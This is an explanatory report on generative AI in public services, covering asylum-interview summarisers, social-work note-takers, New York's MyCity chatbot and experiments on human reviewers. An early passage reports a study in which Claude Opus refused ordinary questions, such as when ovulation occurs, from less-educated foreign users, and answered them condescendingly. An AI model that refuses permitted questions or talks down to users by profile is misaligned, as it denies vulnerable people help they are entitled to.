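People also use language models to find out what they are entitled to and how to appeal. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether answer quality depends on who is asking. They asked each multiple-choice question both without a biography and with a short invented biography of the user. One described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, who came from a Russian village, had little schooling and wrote in broken English.

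One of their experiments varied only the user's education and country. It produced these percentages of correct answers to science questions:

| User | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| US, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iran, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| US, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iran, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

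Claude Opus did much worse for the less educated Iranian user, although it had answered many of the same questions correctly for other users. GPT-4's performance barely changed. Llama 3 did worse for every user with a biography, including the educated American, so its drop is poor evidence of bias against disadvantaged users.

Across the experiments, Claude Opus refused to answer about 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with under 4 percent when the prompt included no user biography. It refused to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about fishing or village life instead. The researchers examined the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users.

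These results would be alarming in a benefits chatbot, but the test exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. Few people begin by telling a chatbot that they had little schooling, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies may be caricatures. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the questions concerned benefits. The risk is more realistic where a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, because it can build a similar profile of a user who never wrote an introduction.

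A better test for someone like Elena would leave out the biography and ask the same question about benefits twice, once in fluent English and once in the English she writes. If the second answer left out a deadline, she would be unlikely to notice.

### Other languages and asylum cases

There is less evidence about people who deal with the state in a language that is rare in models' training data. Abdullah and Orji measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. Nigerian Pidgin scored about 2.8 times as high as standard American English. This suggests that the models process Pidgin less well, apart from any prejudice against its speakers. Results for real Pidgin could differ, because a language model produced the test sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

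The language of a request can also affect a model's judgement. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) compared how models rated the same places and institutions, such as cities and universities, in several languages, and found signs of nationality bias. Rating a university is very different from assessing an asylum claim, but officials who use the same model in two languages should not assume it will give the same advice in both.

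Research on asylum and immigration decisions is at an early stage. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of language models in immigration decisions, describes bias in public administration as an "under-explored area". Researchers could test for bias in asylum interviews directly by giving a model the same account in English and in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, asking it to summarize each version, and counting the facts missing from each summary. A missing date or place could make a truthful applicant look inconsistent.

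### Results from one model to the next

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), researchers gave 14 models paired job applications that differed in the applicant's race or gender. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and a 2026 model showed no racial gap. The researchers suggest that the reversal came from changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. If an agency had corrected for the 2023 model's bias against Black applicants and kept that correction for the 2024 model, it would have increased the newer model's bias against white applicants.

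A test of one model is not a reliable guide to bias in another model from the same year. Llama 3 and Gemma both came out in 2024 and were of similar size, but only Gemma's summaries differed by gender. Llama 3's result may apply only to care records, since Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias when the model summarised Wikipedia content.

A council therefore needs to test the model it uses on the kind of records it keeps, and test again when its supplier changes the model. Rickman published the code for the London study, which ran on a consumer graphics card, so the equipment need not cost much. It is harder to test whether softer wording in the summaries leads to women being given less care. To do this, a council could randomly give its assessors the male or female version of the same summary and compare the hours of care they recommend.

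## Generative AI in live use in public services

The UK Home Office has given two generative AI tools to every caseworker who decides asylum claims. It is the source of the fullest public evidence on how often such tools make mistakes once officials rely on them. Rickman could not measure this because that study tested language models on records prepared for research.

### What the asylum tools do

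An asylum claim usually depends heavily on an interview, and the transcript can run to more than 50 pages. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses it into a short document for the caseworker. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chatbot for staff that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in other countries. For example, a caseworker could ask it how Eritrea treats people who avoid military service.

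*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by Open Rights Group in October 2026, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. Its report draws on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information responses, so most of the facts come from the government, but the conclusions are the group's own. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) states that no published government document names the model.

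All asylum caseworkers have had the policy search tool since July 2025 and the summariser since April 2026. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, gave the summariser's launch date as 27 April in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, but wrote in another answer on the same day that it was not yet in operation. Officials may have drafted the two answers a few days apart, but such contradictions make it harder for MPs to find out what the Home Office is doing.

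Neither tool decides a claim. Caseworkers still have to read all the evidence and open the full country note as well as the chatbot's summary.

### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024, in offices that happened to be available, by comparing caseworkers who had a tool with a smaller group who did not. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the summariser reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent. That implies a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The policy search tool saved 37 minutes a case. The caseworkers recorded these times themselves.

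Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9 percent because they were inaccurate or left something out. Even after this screening, six of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey (23 percent) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. About three-quarters said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but fewer than half thought they contained the right amount of information. Of the 39 people who answered the survey on policy search, 79 percent were confident that it represented the country notes accurately.

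The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found that their quality was about the same with the tools as without them. In the summariser pilot, however, the specialists had removed faulty summaries before caseworkers used them. Since the rollout, caseworkers have received nearly all their summaries without this screening, so the finding offers less reassurance about decisions made with the summariser now.

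The evaluation said the pilot was too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards. One limitation was that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said this was why the summaries saved them little time.

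### Checks since the rollout

When an MP asked in April 2026 about the tools' error rates, Norris repeated the pilot's figures. Newer figures come from Home Office specialists, who checked 203 summaries between April and July. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those, or 15 percent of the original 203, failed again.

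Open Rights Group considers both percentages significantly higher than the pilot's 9 percent, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. But the pilot and the live check used different standards. In the pilot, a missing fact could be enough to remove a summary. In live use, a summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or score it low for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The live check is therefore more lenient about omissions, and the failure rate might be even higher by the pilot's standard.

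The sample is also small. If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, which the Home Office has not confirmed, a 15 percent failure rate is consistent with a true rate between about 10 and 20 percent. Faulty summaries are therefore probably more common in live use than in the pilot, but it is hard to say by how much.

Open Rights Group says the Home Office checked only 0.3 percent of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so this percentage depends on an estimate of roughly 70,000, based on about 17,500 asylum cases a month over four months. If many of those cases did not need a new summary, the Home Office checked a larger share. For example, the share would be 1 percent if it produced 20,000 summaries.

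If the Home Office produced 10,000 summaries and 9 percent were faulty, as in the pilot, 900 would be faulty. Checking 0.3 percent, or 30 summaries, would typically find two or three of the faulty ones and leave nearly 900 in applicants' files. There is about a 6 percent chance that all 30 would be sound. Checking 1 percent would find about nine faulty summaries.

Spot checks are useful for estimating how often a tool goes wrong. Their precision depends mainly on how many summaries the specialists read, and hardly at all on their share of the total. A random sample of 2,000 would narrow the range around 15 percent to about 13 to 17 percent, whether the Home Office had produced 20,000 summaries or 70,000. But even a sample of that size would leave most of the faulty summaries in use, and to catch them somebody has to compare each summary with its transcript.

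In practice that person is the caseworker. Staff can report faulty summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At the pilot's error rate, even 20,000 summaries would include 1,800 faulty ones. Caseworkers are either missing nearly all of the faults or noticing them and not reporting them. Illingworth rightly points out that the seven reports are better evidence of how staff use the inbox than of how accurate the summaries are.

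The policy search tool is checked even less. In April Norris said specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

### Time saved and time spent reading

Ministers say that the summariser saves 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Illingworth sees a contradiction, because the pilot measured those 23 minutes as time spent reviewing transcripts, so the summariser saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes a little too far, because a caseworker may have to return to a transcript she read weeks earlier, and a summary could spare her a second reading. Users in the pilot described it as a refresher. But the Home Office has not published how much of the saving comes from first readings and how much from later ones, and a caseworker who is behind on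 her targets has an obvious reason to skip the first reading.

Many caseworkers are under that kind of pressure. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's report on the second half of 2025, describes a survey in which 84 percent of decision makers said senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. Most also said the standard two-hour interview was too short.

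The inspection also shows that asylum decisions were poor before the summariser arrived. Only 54 percent of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory by the inspectors' count, or 62 percent by the Home Office's. Inspectors found caseworkers who had failed to explore important facts or had asked applicants to keep their answers short. A good summary might help a rushed caseworker remember something in the transcript, but it can't supply answers to questions that were never asked.

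Tuckett found that the policy search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability. Inspectors also found that staff had improperly used general AI tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with those cases. In the survey, 15 percent of decision makers said they had used an AI tool other than the two official ones. Banning the official tools would not necessarily end the use of AI in asylum casework. The Home Office would also have to stop overworked staff from using chatbots on their own phones.

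Any time the tools save has not yet shown up in the overall figures, and saving half an hour on a case makes little difference if the case then waits for months. Open Rights Group calculated that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 percent. Staffing and the number of claims also affect both figures, so they do not show that the summariser slowed anyone down.

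### What applicants and the public know

The Home Office does not tell applicants that AI has summarised their interview. Norris said in April that the department had never given applicants details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed this. He stressed that AI does not make the decisions. The department seems to regard the summariser as office equipment, like a document's search function. Unlike a search function, however, the summariser gives the caseworker wording that is not the applicant's own.

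Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but according to Illingworth they never see the summary. The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt, the standing instructions on what the model should include. If the prompt instructed the model to focus on inconsistencies, for example, every applicant's summary would look less favourable, and no one outside the department would know why.

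Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office says that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. When an MP asked whether the department had followed the AI Playbook, the government's guidance on using AI safely, Norris similarly said that the pilots came first. That explains the pilots, but the Home Office rolled out both tools after the government published the Playbook in February 2025. Ministers have also declined to commission an independent audit, because the tools are still at an early stage.

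Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools while an independent body evaluates them and the borders inspector examines their use. Its staff have also called for an immediate ban, in *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. The published evidence supports an independent evaluation more clearly than a permanent ban, since nobody has compared the summaries with the notes caseworkers would otherwise have made. The evidence is also a reason to worry about the current arrangement, because the Home Office gives caseworkers almost all the summaries unchecked even though it knows that a sizeable share fail its own test.

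### AI note-taking in social work

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 people in 17 local authorities for its study of AI note-taking in social work, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. All had experience of the tools, and most were enthusiastic. Parker explains that social workers spend only about 20 percent of their working week face to face with the people they support, and many said the tools had freed up time for this. Most felt they could choose how to use that time, although one team leader warned that managers might eventually respond by increasing caseloads.

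Besides the "gibberish" and false reports of suicidal thoughts mentioned earlier, some errors had reached official records. The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who had seen wrong names and somebody's remarks about their cat on a child's file. The remarks about the cat are harmless and easy to recognise as a mistake, but a wrong name could attach an allegation to the wrong relative, and a later reader would have no reason to doubt it.

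Interviews like these can show what kinds of errors occur, but not how often. The 39 people interviewed use the tools, so they are likely to be keener on them than colleagues who have avoided them. Parker says there has been no systematic independent evaluation of the products, so a council can't compare their accuracy or bias before it buys one. One product was in use in 85 local authorities last year. Rickman found that one model played down women's needs, but this finding is difficult to apply to any particular council because, as LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* notes, it is unclear which models councils use.

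AI notes can also include things a person would have missed. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues had four South Korean social workers use an AI note-taker for two weeks in older people's homes. The social workers said it brought up information they had missed during interviews. The notes help determine who is eligible for support, so a woman who mentions once, while making tea, that she fell in the bath might get a handrail because the tool recorded it. A two-week trial with four volunteers is too small to show how often this happens.

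Meers and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England to compare attitudes to automated and manual notes, and to automated notes with and without human review. They sorted the carers into enthusiasts, cautious adopters, pragmatists and people who were resistant. Such a survey can help a council decide how to introduce a tool and whether to offer people a choice. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because a carer who has never compared a summary with a recording can't know how good the summary is. Carers' views may also differ from those of the people they care for, whose words the tool records.

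### Why error rates differ so much

There are more measurements of errors in AI notes in medicine, and some of the error rates look far lower than the Home Office's. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences in notes on 450 consultations. About 1.5 percent contained something that was not in the transcript. Some of the researchers worked for a company that sells an AI note-taker.

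Some errors arise in transcription, before any summarising starts. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition software and found that about 1 percent of its transcripts of short recordings contained entire phrases that nobody had said. The rate was 1.7 percent for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2 percent for other speakers. People with aphasia tend to pause for longer, and the software sometimes filled silences with invented words. The Home Office said in April that it did not use AI to transcribe asylum interviews, so its summariser should not have this problem, but council tools that work from a recording could.

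| Source | What the researchers or officials counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office pilot | Summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete | 9% |
| Home Office live checks, first review | Summaries that were unhelpful or inconsistent with the facts | 22% |
| Home Office live checks, failed again at second review | The same | 15% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences with unsupported content | 1.5% |
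| Koenecke and colleagues | Short transcripts with invented phrases | 1% |

The medical figure of 1.5 percent is per sentence, while the Home Office's 9 percent is per summary, so the medical figure is not necessarily better. The medical notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.5 percent chance of containing something invented, about 35 percent of notes would contain at least one such sentence. The share would be lower if errors cluster in a few notes.

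Counting products instead of notes can make the same technology look even worse. Ontario's auditor general reported in 2026 on tests of 20 AI note-taking products for doctors. If 20 products each made a mistake in 5 percent of notes, and testers tried each of them on 20 recordings, about 13 would make at least one mistake. A journalist could fairly report that most of the products failed, even though 95 percent of a doctor's notes would be sound with any of them.

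Reported error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Some studies count only invented statements, while others include omissions, which are often more common. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, 3.5 percent of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information that was missing from the notes. To count omissions, a checker has to judge what was worth including. Two careful doctors will usually agree that a patient never mentioned chest pain, but may disagree about whether a note should say that she lives alone.

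Test conditions also vary, and software has an easier task when actors read a prepared script in a quiet room than when a frightened man speaks through an interpreter. A supplier's published error rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how its product will perform in an asylum interview or a noisy flat. To compare two products, an agency would need to give them the same recordings and have the same people mark the resulting notes without knowing which product wrote which.

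### The DWP's tools and claimants' letters

The DWP has used AI to read letters from claimants. In January 2025 the *Guardian* reported on a system, known as "white mail", that scans the correspondence for signs that a claimant is vulnerable, so that staff can deal with those letters first. The department receives up to 25,000 letters and other items a day, and had previously taken weeks to get through them. According to the newspaper, the department did not tell claimants that AI was reading their letters, which can contain details of their health, bank accounts and children.

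It is unclear how far this tool counts as generative AI, because a model can sort letters without writing anything. The same kind of reading could be used to search old letters for undeclared partners, but this tool's stated purpose is to protect people.

Even when the tool makes nothing up, it can overlook someone in danger. If 250 of a day's 25,000 letters came from people in crisis and the tool missed 5 percent of those, twelve or thirteen people would wait in the ordinary queue. Before the department had the tool, all 250 would have waited, so even an imperfect version could help most of them. But the people it misses could be worse off than before if staff start to assume that unflagged letters are not urgent. The tool probably misses claimants who write about suicide indirectly or in weak English more often than those who state it plainly. The department could check this by having staff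 read a random sample of unflagged letters.

The *Guardian* also reported in January 2025 that officials had dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system, including ones meant to help jobcentre staff and speed up disability payments. The department has had more success with office work. In its trial of Microsoft's Copilot, which drafts emails and summarises documents, it estimated that users saved an average of 19 minutes a day. Neither the trial nor the dropped prototypes show how accurately a language model would assess someone's entitlement.

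### New York's MyCity chatbot

Some governments have let the public use generative AI directly. In October 2023, New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI services, to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024 *The Markup*, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling people they could do things that are illegal in New York. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shop owners could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Ten of *The Markup*'s staff asked the question about vouchers, and all got the wrong answer.

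Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the errors but kept the chatbot online, with warnings that its answers could be wrong, while the city worked on it. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and said he planned to shut it down.

The chatbot could harm people who never used it. If a landlord followed its advice and turned away a family with a voucher, the landlord might eventually have been fined, but the family would already have lost the flat. They would probably not have known that the refusal was based on advice from a city website. A warning on the page would not have helped them, because they would not have seen it.

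Anyone could ask the chatbot a question and compare its answer with the law, so a few journalists could find these errors without the city's permission. Nobody outside the Home Office can test the asylum summariser this way, because the transcripts and summaries are confidential.

### Errors that look like facts

A language model writes an invented sentence in the same confident style as a true one. Johari (2026) argues that the asylum summariser rebuilds an applicant's account without showing where it departs from what he said. Someone who reads "the applicant left home in April" can't tell from the sentence alone whether he said so or the model inferred or invented it.

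Suppose an Orthodox Christian applicant from Eritrea says that soldiers beat him two weeks after Easter in 2024. The model writes "in April", counting from Western Easter on 31 March. But Orthodox Easter was on 5 May, so he meant mid-May, which matches the date of the injury in a doctor's letter in his file. The caseworker now sees two different dates and may take this as a sign that he is lying.

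If the refusal letter mentions the dates, he or his lawyer can point to the transcript and show that he never said April. The error is harder to challenge if the caseworker only gets the impression that he is unreliable and then reads the rest of his account less charitably. The letter may give several other reasons, and nothing in it will show him that the summary played a part.

Errors can also become more convincing as they are copied from one record to another. Suppose an AI note-taker wrongly records that a mother has had suicidal thoughts, and the social worker misses the error. A year later, a colleague preparing for a court hearing finds the sentence in the signed note and copies it into a new assessment. A later reader could take the assessment as confirmation of the note. The mother may learn of the error only when someone asks her about it in court, and her denial may look like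 an attempt to hide the problem.

Social workers' own notes contain mistakes too, and in one way AI note-taking makes a mistake easier to correct. If the council keeps the recording and the mother knows about it, she can use it to prove that she never mentioned suicide, which she could not do if the only record were handwritten notes.

Two changes would make these errors easier to catch. Each sentence in the summary could link to the passage it came from, so that a caseworker could check "in April" in a few seconds. The Home Office could also show applicants the summary, since it already lets them correct the interview record. The Eritrean applicant would be far more likely than a specialist in London to notice the wrong month, but he would need the summary in a language he reads well and enough time to read it before the caseworker decided his claim.

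## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

Governments that use these tools usually answer complaints about errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Home Office says this about its asylum summariser, the DWP about its fraud models and Udbetaling Danmark about its data unit. The EU's AI Act relies on much the same idea. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that the Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and expects overseers to detect errors and discriminatory results.

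### What a reviewer needs

Whether a human reviewer protects Elena depends on the reviewer's working conditions. The reviewer needs the recording of the interview, not just the summary, and time to play it. She also needs enough knowledge of the benefit to see why it matters that Elena lies down after climbing the stairs, some reason to suspect that the software's output is wrong, and the authority to depart from it. A reviewer who has the recording but only four minutes per case is little better off than one without it. HMRC's temporary staff, who stopped Child Benefit payments without first checking payroll records, had little evidence to go on.

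Reviewers can also introduce errors by overruling software that was right. Suppose software is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. If a reviewer corrects six of those errors but overturns 5 percent of the 90 correct results, she leaves four errors and adds four or five, so eight or nine cases end up wrong. In general, the final error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w, where e is the software's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of correct results she overturns.

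### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over their own judgement or contrary evidence. It can lead them to follow bad advice or miss a problem the software did not flag.

Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists much less accurate, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

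Experiments on public-sector decisions have found much less automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

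The second study, with 904 people, got the same result but also found selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third study tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations, such as a lasting difference between civil servants and the public. The null results on automation bias also show only that people did not trust an algorithm more than an expert, so they don't rule out that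 people trust both too much.

An experiment with 124 street-level police officers and a mock algorithm also found no automation bias. It did find signs of confirmation bias, meaning that officers trusted the algorithm's advice when it matched their own view. If benefits officials behave the same way, they will tend to miss errors they would have made themselves.

Automation bias seems to vary with who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts doing familiar work. The radiologists are an exception, so expertise does not always prevent automation bias.

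### An experiment on discriminatory recommendations

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct a model that discriminates. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well at adding numbers or had repaid more in a lending game.

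A third of the participants decided alone. The rest saw grades from one of two predictive models. The "generic" model favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. It used gender and nationality, which the "fair" model left out.

People deciding alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, people discriminated against women and Italians. Participants were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

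Participants did not follow either model very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Even this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias. The researchers conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, but their results show that those preferences affected choices just as much when there was no model. The fair model did not remove people's prejudices, and there is no sign that it strengthened them.

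EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Its experiment supports this, but reviewers had very little information to work with. They had the same six facts about each applicant as the generic model, so they could disagree with a grade but had no file to check for mistakes. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

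In a University of Washington experiment, participants picked three of five job candidates, and their choices mirrored the simulated AI's racial bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. But participants had little reason to reject the AI's recommendations because the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, whereas benefit claims are rarely so evenly matched.

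### Reviewing a summary or a draft

An official who reviews a risk score may be swayed by it, but she still has all the evidence, including the claim form and the payslips. If she reviews a summary instead, she sees only the evidence the software included. The official in Elena's case could therefore be wrong about the stairs without any automation bias.

Many people who read an AI summary don't go back to the source. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites research showing that people who see an AI summary of search results are less likely to click on the links. It also cites an experiment in which summaries made polarised social media discussions look balanced.

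A language model may leave out important details. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes related to the family's goals, especially in complex cases.

Much of the experimental evidence on AI-written text comes from medicine. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, had ten junior doctors edit summaries of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. A language model had written one summary of each stay, and the patient's own doctors had written another. The editors had ten minutes with the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. They changed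 32 percent of the AI text and 45 percent of the doctors' text.

Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They rated the AI accounts as more complete. But in 52 of 200 comparisons they judged that the doctors' account had fewer false statements, and in 19 that the AI account did. Most of the differences were slight.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* says the result raised concerns about people trusting polished AI output. The polish may have mattered, but the junior doctors did not know which accounts AI had written, so they could not have been deferring to AI. The AI accounts may also have contained more errors before the doctors reviewed them. That would fit *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which found more errors in AI-written summaries than in doctors' own, though few were likely to cause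 serious harm.

Biro and colleagues planted errors, which gives a clearer measure of what reviewers miss. In the study, described in PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Yet 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use, Medical Economics reports. The researchers suggest that the doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine.

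The experiment closest to benefits work is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP food assistance. Most also saw suggested answers from a simulated chatbot with preset accuracy.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
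| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average. But on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, which would reduce a 75 percent accuracy rate to 25 percent.

Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always right scored 65 percent, compared with 22 percent for those without one. They would have scored 100 percent by copying its answers. They seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, which is the skill a human reviewer is supposed to provide.

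The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so the experiment measured what caseworkers could spot from memory. In their normal work, they could check the policy manual. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, so a wrong answer might discourage someone from applying but would not itself be a refusal.

### What helps reviewers find errors

NYU Langone responded to its study by linking every fact in an AI summary to its source. Other research gives good reason to expect this to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check, but can otherwise increase it.

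Links help much less with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link to click. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received AI-written summaries with citations, according to TechTarget. Epocrates reports that missing information was the most common problem (25 percent), invented content was rare (2 percent), and the doctors never reported a citation error. For Elena, highlighting the parts of the transcript that the summary did not use would be more useful, because the official could skim them.

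Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This suits risk scores, because an official can judge the file before seeing the score. It is harder to apply to summaries, because the official would have to read the whole transcript first.

The evidence for lighter caseloads is indirect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on the machine, and studies in which people relied on it less when they were held accountable for their decisions. A direct test would give some officials fewer cases than their colleagues and count how many planted errors each group caught.

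Training may not be enough to make reviewers catch AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, ChatGPT's advice included serious errors planted by the researchers. Those doctors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than the others. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

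### What laboratory tasks leave out

Errors are common in these experiments. About 22 percent of the drafts in Biro's study contained one, and 30 percent of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. An official who encounters a serious error once a month may be much less watchful than a doctor who encounters four in an afternoon. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors using AI note-taking tools change a median of 9 percent of the words and sign nearly one note in seven unchanged. Some of those notes will have needed no changes, so these figures don't measure how many errors doctors miss.

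People may also work more carefully when they know they are in a study. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. A language model drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, which the officials could edit. The officials rated the tool highly, and their questions were much better than those in the state's past cases. But officials in the trial who worked without the tool did just as well and took no longer. An agency that had looked only at past cases and user satisfaction would have credited the software with the improvement.

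Other differences work in reviewers' favour. A real official can ring the claimant, ask a colleague or notice that a letter contradicts the summary. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a predictive model. A technical fault made the model show some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow these than correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account, whereas an asylum caseworker who skips the transcript has only the summary to go on.

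## The legal right to challenge an automated decision

European and British law give people special rights against automated decisions, but the strongest apply only where no person was meaningfully involved. If an official looks over Elena's file and signs the refusal, she may lose those rights, whether or not the official would have noticed a mistake.

### What a person may demand in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly agreed to it, or if a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human review, explain their point of view and contest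 the decision.

A benefits agency would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Article 22 requires only that the authorising law provide "suitable" safeguards. A claimant refused by a ministry's software therefore depends on the safeguards her own parliament enacted, without the minimum set of rights that the GDPR itself gives a borrower refused by a bank's software.

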